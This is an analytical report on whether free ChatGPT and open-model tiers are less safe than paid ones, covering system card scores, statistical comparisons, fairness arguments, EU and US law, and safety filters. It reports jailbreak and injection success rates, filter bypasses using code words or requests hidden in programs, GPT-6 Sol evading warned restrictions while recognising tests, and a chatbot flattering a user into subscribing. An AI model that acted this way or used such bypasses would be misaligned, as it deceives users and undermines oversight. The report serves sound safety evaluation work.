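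OpenAI's own figures from the same month also show better results for subscribers, though the gap is much smaller. The GPT-5 system card reports that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. If both groups had started at the same rate, free users would have been left with about a quarter more sycophancy than subscribers. But the two groups may ask for different things, and we can't tell their starting rates from these percentages.

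### Luna and Sol in August 2026

The system card for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 allows a more recent comparison, because it separately scores Luna, the free default, and Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI built its tests of forbidden content around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

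In the first three groups of the table, the percentages show how many responses kept to OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden content** | | |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Gore | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 91.4% | 97.4% |
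| Sexual content involving minors | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| **Users under 18** | | |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| **Simulated long conversations** | | |
| Mental health | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 96.1% | 96.5% |
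| Self-harm | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| **Other tests** | | |
| Jailbreaks | Similar to recent predecessors | Similar to recent predecessors |
| Known injection attacks resisted | 100% | No score, but "on-par" with earlier models |
| HealthBench score | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Professional score | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Fall in factual errors from GPT-5.5 Instant, ordinary prompts | About 60% | About 30% |
| Fall in factual errors from GPT-5.5 Instant, high-stakes prompts | About 60% | Over 60% |

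OpenAI published 21 pairs of policy adherence scores for Sol and Luna, including scores from four tests with images. Sol did better on 11 and Luna on 10. Most of the differences are small, and OpenAI tested whether each model's scores differed significantly from those of GPT-5.5 Instant, not from the other model's.

The largest difference was on gore, where Sol broke the policy in 23.5 per cent of the difficult conversations, compared with 13.5 per cent for Luna. Sol also did worse on sexual content, although OpenAI adds a separate safeguard to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users.

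In long conversations about self-harm, the increase in unsafe responses since June is larger than the difference between the plans. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which served everyone, gave unsafe responses 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for Sol and 8.9 per cent for Luna, so paying evidently gave no protection against the decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried Sol with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

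In the jailbreak test, attackers could change their approach over several messages. OpenAI scored the models on whether they gave meaningful help with something harmful and plotted the results for different numbers of attempts. Other safeguards in ChatGPT, such as classifiers, make a successful jailbreak much less likely than these results suggest.

The larger model isn't consistently better at resisting injected instructions either. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against the mid-sized Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. These tests used the July versions, which OpenAI continued to use in Codex and Work.

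### Where Sol is better

Sol's clearest advantage is in knowledge. It scored only 1.7 points higher than Luna on HealthBench, which uses realistic health conversations and criteria written by physicians, but 9.9 points higher on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians.

Patients' questions are probably more like those in the general test. But someone with a complicated illness may ask something close to a clinician's question, and a free user is more likely to get an incomplete or mistaken answer. The score also depends on completeness, so a ten-point difference doesn't mean ten per cent more answers are dangerous.

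Both models improved on GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 38.4 on the professional test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* had described that model's health performance as similar to that of the company's latest frontier models. After August, free users had a model that scored 5.7 points higher than their previous one, and subscribers had one that scored 15.6 points higher.

The factual tests show a similar gap on ordinary questions but not on the most serious ones. On general factual questions and on conversations in which users had previously reported mistakes, Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Luna made roughly 30 per cent fewer. Luna therefore made about 75 per cent more errors than Sol. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, Luna's improvement was at least as large as Sol's.

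This is somewhat reassuring, because those errors are the most likely to hurt someone. But OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, and described Sol's improvements as more consistent overall. The improvements are also measured against an older model's error rate, so a large reduction could still leave many errors.

### What the August tests leave out

OpenAI ran its safety tests at each model's lowest reasoning setting, without system-level safeguards. The results fairly compare Luna for a free user who doesn't press Think with Sol for a subscriber who leaves the slider on Instant.

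The August card has no safety scores for High, so it doesn't show what a subscriber gains from choosing that setting. With High, Sol might resist injected instructions better, as several other models did with more reasoning, but it might not get better at recognising harmful requests. The card also has no safety scores for Think, which free users can select. OpenAI used the highest reasoning setting to assess dangerous capabilities because it wanted to know the most a model could do. Those assessments and the safety tests measure different things, so comparing their results wouldn't show the effect of reasoning.

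The scores also can't separate the effect of Luna's size from that of its training. For example, Luna's better result on gore is unlikely to come from using less compute and more likely comes from a difference in training.

Since Go subscribers also get Luna, the comparison is between cheaper and more expensive plans.

### The October versions

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published a new system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*. OpenAI's documents conflict on whether free users ever received GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats. If they didn't, the August scores still apply to the free plan.

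Two articles from a Chinese financial news service report the October results: 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) and 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The table gives the corresponding GPT-5.6 score in brackets where there is one. Some of these scores differ slightly from the August figures, probably because OpenAI retested the older models.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
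| Self-harm | 89.6% (93.4%) | 90.1% (93.2%) |
| Gore | No significant fall reported | 81.2% (86.7%) |
| Sexual content | No significant fall reported | 89.9% (97.1%) |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | Significant fall, no figure found | 73.4% (92.7%) |
| Jailbreaks over several messages | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attempts to override instructions resisted | 99.99% | 99.79% |
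| Instructions hidden in outside content resisted | 97.13% | 95.80% |
| HealthBench Professional score | No figure found | 48.2 (44.1) |
| Factual errors | Fewer on nearly every measure | Fewer on nearly every measure |

GPT-6 Luna resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, no matter how many attempts the attacker had. If free users got GPT-6 Luna, their model was harder to jailbreak in this test than the one subscribers had used a few weeks earlier. On this measure, better training can evidently outweigh a difference in size. Both GPT-6 models scored slightly lower than their September versions, but the margins of error largely overlapped.

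In the test of attempts to override instructions, Sol failed in 0.01 per cent of cases and Luna in 0.21 per cent. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, but it means Luna failed about 21 times as often. Because OpenAI rounded the scores to two decimal places, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 14 to 43.

Both failure rates are very low for a single attempt. In 100 independent attempts at these rates, an attacker would have about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 19 per cent chance against Luna. The difference therefore matters mainly for applications that strangers can attack repeatedly.

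In tests with instructions hidden in outside content, Luna failed 4.20 per cent of the time and Sol 2.87 per cent. Luna had done better than Sol in the July tests, so a single system card is a poor basis for deciding which model is safer. The tests may have changed in between, so the reversal doesn't show that Luna became more vulnerable.

Luna's HealthBench Professional score rose to 48.2, still below the 54.0 that Sol had reached in August. The average length of Luna's answers also rose, from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. OpenAI deducts points for length because longer answers can meet more of the physicians' criteria. Without that deduction, Luna would have scored 57.8.

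The paid model did worse in one test. With reasoning at its maximum, GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions it had been warned about in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Both rates had fallen, from 34 and 27 per cent respectively. OpenAI cautioned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes use this to justify breaking the rules. The models also mistook legitimate restrictions for injected instructions and ignored them, so the rates may not reflect how either model behaves in real work.

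Sol is also much better than Luna at cybersecurity tasks, scoring 82.62 per cent on the ExploitBench test compared with Luna's 44.66 per cent. A criminal who jailbroke both models would therefore probably get more useful help from Sol with an attack on a computer system.

### OpenAI's explanation for the declines

The largest decline shown for either model was in the test of emotional reliance for users under 18, where GPT-6 Luna broke OpenAI's policy in 26.6 per cent of the difficult cases, up from 7.3 per cent for its predecessor. Sol's score on this test also fell significantly, but without its new score, the results can't show whether teenagers on the free plan were worse off than those on a paid one. Both models also did significantly worse on age-restricted and sexual content for under-18s, and Luna did worse on gore.

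华尔街见闻 reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had become more willing to answer informational questions about sensitive subjects. Human reviewers found that most of the responses that broke the rules were not severe. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block some content for minors, and it warned that the difficult test cases don't show how often ordinary users would see such responses.

This explanation is plausible for self-harm and sexual content, where the same fact can be useful or harmful depending on who asks. It seems to fit emotional reliance less well, because a chatbot can encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it without answering any factual question, and blocking explicit content might not prevent that.

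Rationing compute is unlikely to be the main cause, because both models became less safe. OpenAI trained the two models similarly, and a change meant to reduce needless refusals could have made both less safe. Rationing might still explain why Luna got worse in more categories, but so could the details of its training.

The October scores may already be out of date for Luna. OpenAI's list of system cards, *Deployment safety*, includes an addendum on GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October.

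### Free and paid access to the same model

Comparing free and paid access to the same open model removes differences in size and training. Some companies that run open models offer developers both, and Failure-First's *Safety as a Paid Feature* (2026) compares them for seven models. Each comparison includes only harmful prompts that both versions had answered.

The strongest result was for DeepSeek R1. The free version complied with 12 of 18 prompts (66.7 per cent) and the paid version with 3 (16.7 per cent).

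Failure-First assessed the difference with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these:

1. Set aside every prompt on which both versions complied or both refused, because it doesn't show which is safer.
2. Count how often only the free version complied and how often only the paid version did.
3. Calculate how likely such an uneven split would be if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.

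For DeepSeek R1, the published figures imply nine prompts on which only the free version complied and none on which only the paid version did. If either version had been equally likely to be the one that complied, the chance of all nine disagreements going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. Under a broader definition of compliance, there were 12 disagreements, all in the same direction as before, and the probability falls to about 0.0005.

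Random variation can't easily explain this. The same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, but that should happen on both versions.

| Model | Free version complied | Paid version complied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0.004 |
| Devstral | 37.5% | 0% | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.9 points more than paid | | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.1% | 77.8% | 0.006 |

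The paid version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with more than twice as many harmful requests as the free version, the opposite of the pattern for DeepSeek R1. The paid version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B also did worse than the free one.

Anyone who runs several tests has to allow for luck. With seven models and the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. A simple and rather strict correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests:

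0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.007

The results for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B pass this stricter threshold, but in opposite directions. The result for Devstral doesn't pass it. The data therefore suggest that free and paid access to the same model can differ substantially, but not that the free version is generally less safe.

Even this conclusion is fragile, because Failure-First used two definitions of compliance. Correcting for 14 tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0036. Neither result in the table would then be significant, although the broader DeepSeek R1 result would be.

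The free version complied more often for five of the seven models. Failure-First gives a p-value of 0.23, which counts only splits in which the free version does worse. Counting splits in either direction raises it to 0.45, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time if free and paid versions were equally safe.

### A correction and what it reveals

Failure-First originally reported a larger difference between the free and paid versions of Llama 3.3. Across 203 prompts, only the free version complied in 45 cases, 3.75 times the number in which only the paid version complied. A review then found that in 29 of those 45 cases, the paid version had returned an error or no text at all, which the original analysis had counted as a refusal.

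Failure-First then limited the analysis to prompts that both versions had properly answered. Only the free version complied in nine cases and only the paid version in five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failure-First published the correction on 25 March 2026 and explained the mistake clearly. The article's full title still describes free models as less safe than paid ones, a stronger claim than the corrected results justify.

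Any comparison of free and paid plans could mistake failures to answer for refusals. If the free service is overloaded and often returns nothing, this mistake would make it look safer. Researchers need to record the two separately.

### What could cause the differences

Failure-First proposes three reasons why a free version might be less safe. The company running it might store the model at lower precision, leave out safety instructions to save tokens, or skip some filters. The first two ration compute, but skipping filters removes system-level safeguards, even if the company also does it to save money.

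The project couldn't inspect how the companies ran the models, so it couldn't test any of these explanations. The free and paid versions may also have used different sampling settings. None of the explanations readily accounts for GPT-OSS-120B being safer on the free version, unless the company applied the savings to the paid version or the safeguards to the free one.

Failure-First argues that a difference as large as DeepSeek R1's would justify a recall if it occurred in a medical device. Eighteen prompts from a small project's exploratory work are too little evidence to support that comparison. The project also measured whether models agreed to harmful requests, not whether their answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

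The results apply to developers who connect their own software to a model, so they provide no evidence about free accounts on ChatGPT or DeepSeek's own chatbot. A developer who tests an application with paid access and then switches to free access should repeat the safety tests, even if the model's name stays the same.

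## What an equal safety guarantee would mean

Luna and Sol scored about the same on most of OpenAI's August safety tests. But a provider that wanted to promise free users equal safety would first have to decide whether that meant the same written policy, the same safeguards, the same rate of unsafe answers, or the same amount of resulting harm.

### Four kinds of equality

Equal policy means that the same written rules apply to everyone. OpenAI seems to meet this standard. In OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, one set of usage policies covers all users, and the extra protections depend on age. The only difference it describes between plans is that adults on Free and Go may see advertisements. Equal policy is easy to provide, because a company can publish a rule without changing how its models answer.

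Equal safeguards would mean the same filters, age checks and monitoring on every plan. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, while the paid version asks for the user's age without verifying it. OpenAI lists age prediction among its protections and doesn't limit it to any plan, but predicting a user's age doesn't verify it. Even identical safeguards can give unequal results, because more attacks get past a shared filter when the model behind it fails more often.

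Under an equal-rates guarantee, the same questions would produce unsafe answers equally often on each plan. A provider could achieve this in different ways, such as by using a stricter filter for the smaller model. The rates would have to match on each subject, because a model that is worse on self-harm and better on gore could have the same average as the other model.

Equal harm is the most demanding standard, because harm also depends on the users:

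expected harm per user = risky questions asked × rate of unsafe answers × chance that an unsafe answer causes harm

In a hypothetical service, every user asks ten questions about medicines a year, and 1 in 10,000 answers is unsafe on both the free and paid plans. Free users are less likely to have a doctor who would catch the mistake, so an unsafe answer is twice as likely to hurt them.

| | Free | Paid |
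|---|---|---|
| Users | 9 million | 1 million |
| Questions about medicines per year | 90 million | 10 million |
| Unsafe answers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an unsafe answer causes harm | 10% | 5% |
| Cases of harm | 900 | 50 |
| Cases of harm per million users | 100 | 50 |

Free and paid answers cause harm at the same rate, but the free plan has 18 times as many cases of harm. This is partly because it has nine times as many users, which doesn't make any individual free user worse off. But the average free user also encounters twice as many cases as the average paid user, and to remove that difference the provider would have to make free answers cause harm half as often as paid ones.

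The number of users still matters when a provider decides where to spend money on safety. Halving the rate of unsafe answers on the free plan would prevent 450 cases of harm a year, while eliminating unsafe answers on the paid plan would prevent only 50.

No provider can promise equal harm across plans, because harm also depends on things it doesn't control, such as whether a user has a doctor. It can promise equal rates of unsafe behaviour, but it could keep that promise by making the paid plan less safe, which would help nobody. A safety floor, or minimum that every plan must meet, avoids this problem. The provider can set the floor with its most vulnerable users in mind and let any plan exceed it.

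### The case that a gap is unfair

Failure-First followed its comparison of free and paid access with an ethics report, which argues that safety shouldn't depend on ability to pay. The core of the argument is:

1. People who can't afford to pay bear the extra risk.
2. They can't see it.
3. The provider could remove it.
4. It is unfair to leave people with a hidden, avoidable risk because they can't pay.
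5. Therefore, a safety gap between free and paid plans is unfair.

Premise 1 is partly true. According to Failure-First, free users are likely to include disproportionate numbers of students, small organisations and people in poorer countries, though it acknowledges that it lacks comprehensive data. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* raises the possibility that people at risk of psychosis are more often poor. If so, some of the people least able to pay are also the most easily harmed. But free chatbots are so widely used that many users could presumably afford a subscription and don't want one.

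The premise also doesn't fit most jailbreaks, because they mainly endanger people other than the user. Weak jailbreak resistance on a free plan is therefore more a public safety problem than a question of fairness to free users.

Premise 2 is mostly true. OpenAI publishes separate safety scores for Luna and Sol, but to use them, a free user would have to find a technical document and know which model they had. Someone who is losing touch with reality is especially unlikely to do this. A prominent warning would help people who could switch to a paid plan but leave everyone else with little choice.

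Premise 3 depends on the cause of the gap. Failure-First calls the computation needed to make AI safe the "alignment tax", and argues that providers could offer equal safety if this is a small share of their total computation. It clearly is for some protections, such as Howard and colleagues' refusal check and ChatGPT's safety notes. A small model's limited knowledge of rare illnesses is harder to fix. Giving everyone the larger model would solve much of the problem, but would be much more expensive.

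To support premise 4, Failure-First draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. Rawls thought they would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Failure-First concludes that no rational person would choose a system in which safety varied with ability to pay.

That conclusion is too strong. Someone who didn't know whether they would be rich or poor might accept a slightly less safe free chatbot if the savings kept it free. Failure-First replies that the savings go to the provider. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the provider's costs, so Rawls's test doesn't settle the matter.

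The ethics report also uses the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges social arrangements by what people are able to do with their lives. On this view, a chatbot that gives people false information about their health can reduce their control over their lives. The approach supports a minimum level of safety for everyone, whoever keeps the savings, but it doesn't require every plan to be equally safe.

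### Cheap cars and cheap seats

Comparisons with cars and air travel help test the objections to this argument. A cheap car must pass the same mandatory crash tests as an expensive one, so all cars share a minimum level of safety, although the expensive car may protect its passengers better than the tests require. Aircraft passengers share nearly all of their safety, since someone in a cheap seat gets less legroom but has the same engines and pilots as someone in first class.

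ChatGPT was more like the aircraft until August 2026, when OpenAI gave Free and Plus users different models for quick questions. The two plans are now more like two cars from the same manufacturer, though they have some things in common, such as usage policies.

One objection is that requiring equal safety could lead a company to withdraw its free chatbot, which may be safer than no chatbot. This is a serious concern for people who have no doctor to ask. However, the Florida Attorney General's complaint, which presents only one side of a lawsuit, cites a study in which people who used AI to identify a medical condition were wrong as often as people who tried on their own. That finding is a reason to measure the benefit of free access instead of assuming it.

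A carmaker can't excuse a failed crash test by saying that its customers would otherwise ride motorcycles. But very strict tests could make new cars so expensive that some people would keep older, more dangerous ones. The objection is therefore a good reason not to set the minimum too high, but it doesn't justify leaving out cheap protection. An airline that removed the seat belts from economy class couldn't defend itself by pointing out that driving is more dangerous than flying. Failure-First would accept the access argument only if users knew about the difference and the provider couldn't make the free plan equally safe without abolishing it.

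Another objection is that paying users face risks of their own. Stronger models can give criminals better help, and an agent that works on someone's files can do more damage than a chatbot that only talks. Vulnerable people also subscribe. According to the Florida complaint, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, then told him he needed a paid subscription to develop it, and he subscribed immediately.

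This is a good answer to the claim that free users are worse off in every respect, but it doesn't justify any particular gap. Greater risks on the paid tier don't excuse weaker safeguards on the free tier, just as a fast car's dangers don't excuse weak brakes on a slow one. The aircraft comparison is less useful here because all the passengers travel at the same speed.

The remaining objection is that people accept differences in quality in almost everything they buy. The car and aircraft comparisons both support this, and most people also accept that an expensive car can be somewhat safer. A free model that knows less than a paid one can be acceptable for the same reason, if it meets a decent minimum. The aircraft is the better comparison for filters and crisis notices the provider has already built. These cost little to extend to everyone, so there is rarely a good reason to reserve them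 for subscribers.

### When lower quality becomes lower safety

Giving a free user a weaker essay makes the product lower in quality, but giving them the wrong dose for a medicine makes it less safe. Many answers fall between these two, so a provider needs a rule for deciding which ones count as safety problems.

One usable rule is that an answer is unsafe if someone who reasonably relied on it would put themselves or others at foreseeable risk of serious harm that they couldn't easily notice in time. Other shortcomings are matters of quality.

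| Answer | Foreseeable serious harm? | Could the user notice in time? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay with a weak argument | No | Yes | Quality |
| A drug dose ten times too high | Yes | Probably not | Safety |
| "I don't know, so ask a pharmacist" | Unlikely | Yes | Quality |
| Advice to rest when the symptoms suggest a brain haemorrhage | Yes | Probably not | Safety |

The last example is based on a case in the Florida complaint. Two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to an AI system. It correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

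A harder case is a tenant who pastes an eviction notice into a chatbot and asks for a polite letter to the landlord. The paid model writes the letter and points out that the notice gives the tenant 14 days to reply to the court. The free model writes an equally good letter but doesn't mention the deadline.

Under the rule, the free answer fails on safety, even though both models did what the tenant asked. The tenant could lose their home by missing the deadline, which was stated in the notice, and nothing in the free answer would alert them to it. If the tenant had mentioned only a disagreement with the landlord, there would have been little reason to expect a deadline, and whether to include a general reminder about deadlines would have been a matter of quality.

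The answer should also count as unsafe if the notice had dropped out of a small context window, because the user supplied the information and the provider chose the size of the window.

The rule leaves room for argument about what counts as "serious" or "reasonable", and a provider would often prefer to classify a failure as one of quality rather than safety. The rule also can't be applied to an overall score. Luna's ten-point deficit on HealthBench Professional could come mainly from missing explanations, which affect quality, or from missing warnings, which affect safety. Someone would have to examine the criteria Luna failed to meet to find out which.

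### European law

From 9 December 2026, a new EU law will make companies liable for harm from defective software, even if they weren't at fault. The law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers AI systems that people use over the internet and applies to commercial products "whether in return for payment or free of charge". It exempts free and open-source software only when the supplier has no commercial purpose. ChatGPT's free plan is commercial, since OpenAI shows advertisements on it. According to a chart by the privacy association IAPP (2024), supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial activity.

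Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The directive's list of circumstances doesn't include price, but the list isn't exhaustive. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability through its terms of service. A notice that free answers may be less reliable therefore wouldn't by itself protect the company from liability.

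But the directive doesn't require equal safety. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so an injured free user couldn't win simply by showing that Sol would have given a safer answer. Like the crash tests, the directive sets a minimum that more expensive products may exceed.

It also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the tenant who lost their home might have no claim under it. Nor does it cover discrimination by itself, although other laws may apply to both.

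A free user who sued would have to prove the defect, the harm, and that the defect caused the harm. If the claim was plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include safety tests of the free model. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court would have to presume a defect once the user showed that one was likely, and the company could then try to disprove it.

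Companies can avoid liability for a defect if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge available. Failure-First argues that its published results rule out this defence. The results may make little difference, because a provider that can test its own free model would struggle to use the defence anyway.

Courts will have to decide whether the directive covers a chatbot's wrong answers. Under the directive, information such as the content of e-books isn't a product, and a company could argue that a wrong answer is also just information. An injured user could reply that the software generated the answer, and that the directive holds manufacturers responsible when software behaves in unexpected ways.

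The new rules also don't apply to products already on the market, and GPT-5.6 Luna came out in August. A substantially modified product counts as new, but it is unclear whether replacing the model behind ChatGPT's free plan would qualify. Each member state must write the directive into its own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament.

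The EU's AI Act currently does less for free users. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to disclose when people are interacting with an AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Its stricter duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, start in December 2027. These duties cover eight categories of use, and a general chatbot doesn't fall into one just because people ask it about their health.

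Failure-First points out that the Act doesn't require a separate assessment of each plan, even for high-risk systems. A company could have its paid version assessed and then offer a less safe free version under the same approval. Failure-First also suggests that a less safe free plan could be unlawful discrimination, but this argument relies heavily on the rules for high-risk systems and on a legal theory for which it cites no court ruling.

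The EU could still add to these rules. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules.

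### American law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state, whether it is free or paid. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT may well qualify, although people also use it for many other purposes.

The operator must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows are minors, it must also give break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

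These rules require equal safeguards, but they don't ensure equal rates of unsafe answers, because a protocol could work less well with a smaller model. The duties to minors also depend on whether the operator knows the user is a minor, so a teenager who uses a free chatbot without an account may get less protection. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The law limits the reports to listed information, which doesn't include a breakdown by plan, so they won't show whether free users received fewer referrals than they needed.

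The state lawsuits against OpenAI rely mainly on consumer protection. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

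Free users aren't excluded from this kind of legal claim. Florida's consumer law covers services that a company provides "by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the state argues that users give valuable data as well as money in exchange for ChatGPT. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe without specifying a plan, the advertising presumably has to be true of the free version too.

Florida's complaint mentions that the computing power a user gets depends on their subscription, and alleges that the free version has weaker age checks. But it uses the age checks to argue that OpenAI fails to protect children, and doesn't present the difference between plans as a wrong in itself. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would expose OpenAI to claims far beyond this case. The EU directive already treats software as a product.

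None of these laws requires a provider to compare the safety of its free and paid plans, tell users about any difference, or remove it. No pending US bill seems to require this either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as part of a wider set of chatbot bills, so a state could still add such a requirement.

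## How a provider could set a safety floor and show that it holds

Even if a smaller model or a shorter reasoning budget makes some answers less safe, free users are less protected only if nothing else compensates (premise 3). Several protections don't depend on the model that writes the answer, so a provider could apply them equally to all users.

### Filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to defend against jailbreaks. The developers write a "constitution" listing harmful and acceptable kinds of content, generate training examples from it, and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

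*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter added 23 per cent to the compute and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, and presents a successor that uses less compute. It also reports that attackers could get around the original filter by scattering a harmful request through a harmless-looking computer program, or by telling the model to answer in code words, such as calling chemical reagents food flavourings. Two attacks of this kind also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other.

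The successor works in stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model, scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches this stage.
3. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to block the answer.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses numbers the model has already calculated. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

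Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for the test | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
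| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is much more certain than the gain in robustness, which was measured from very few vulnerabilities. The new system's refusal rate is far below the 0.38 per cent originally reported, but only slightly below that of the rebuilt version.

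If the 23 per cent figure applied to the rebuilt version too, the newest system would add about 0.8 per cent to the cost of an answer. That share would be larger on a free tier. If the free model cost a twentieth as much to run as the one Anthropic protected, and the separate classifier cost the same as before, the newest system would add about 16 per cent, compared with 460 per cent for the 2025 design. A provider therefore had a financial reason to leave such a filter off a cheap model, and the newer design removes most of that reason.

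OpenAI's safeguards differ by model. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described new activation classifiers, which monitor the model and can intervene while it is writing. The card mentions them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, and the August versions kept the same safeguards, so free users probably don't have this layer. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to what each model can do, and Luna is the least capable of the three at cyberattacks. That is a reasonable basis for the decision, although OpenAI puts all three models in the same High risk category.

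Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute that filters need when a request is hard to judge. A filter can reason about such a request before deciding, but this is slow. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) started with a filter that writes out the best innocent interpretation of a request, the best harmful one, and a comparison. They trained a second filter, LR-GUARD, to do the equivalent with 32 special tokens that it processes all at once. LR-GUARD was 19 times as fast as the original on single requests and 11 times as fast on batches of 50, with similar accuracy.

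LR-GUARD did less well on unfamiliar data. Islam and colleagues report F1 scores between 84 and 89 on the kind of data it had trained on, and between 69 and 83 on other datasets. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a filter catches with the share of flagged requests that are harmful. LR-GUARD also has 8 billion parameters, so it would use 40 per cent as much compute per token as a free model with 20 billion active parameters.

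Blocking works best when nobody should get the answer, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. It is a poor response to someone who is suicidal, because that person needs a good reply.

### Age-based blocks

Some rules apply only to teenagers, so a provider has to estimate which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether a user is under 18 and, if so, moves them to a version with less graphic content and no romantic roleplay. The system treats the user as a teenager when its prediction is uncertain or it lacks information, and adults can verify their age to leave the restricted version.

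This takes little compute, because the provider estimates a user's age once and uses the estimate for many answers. If OpenAI applied the same default to people without accounts, whom it knows least about, they would get stricter protection than subscribers.

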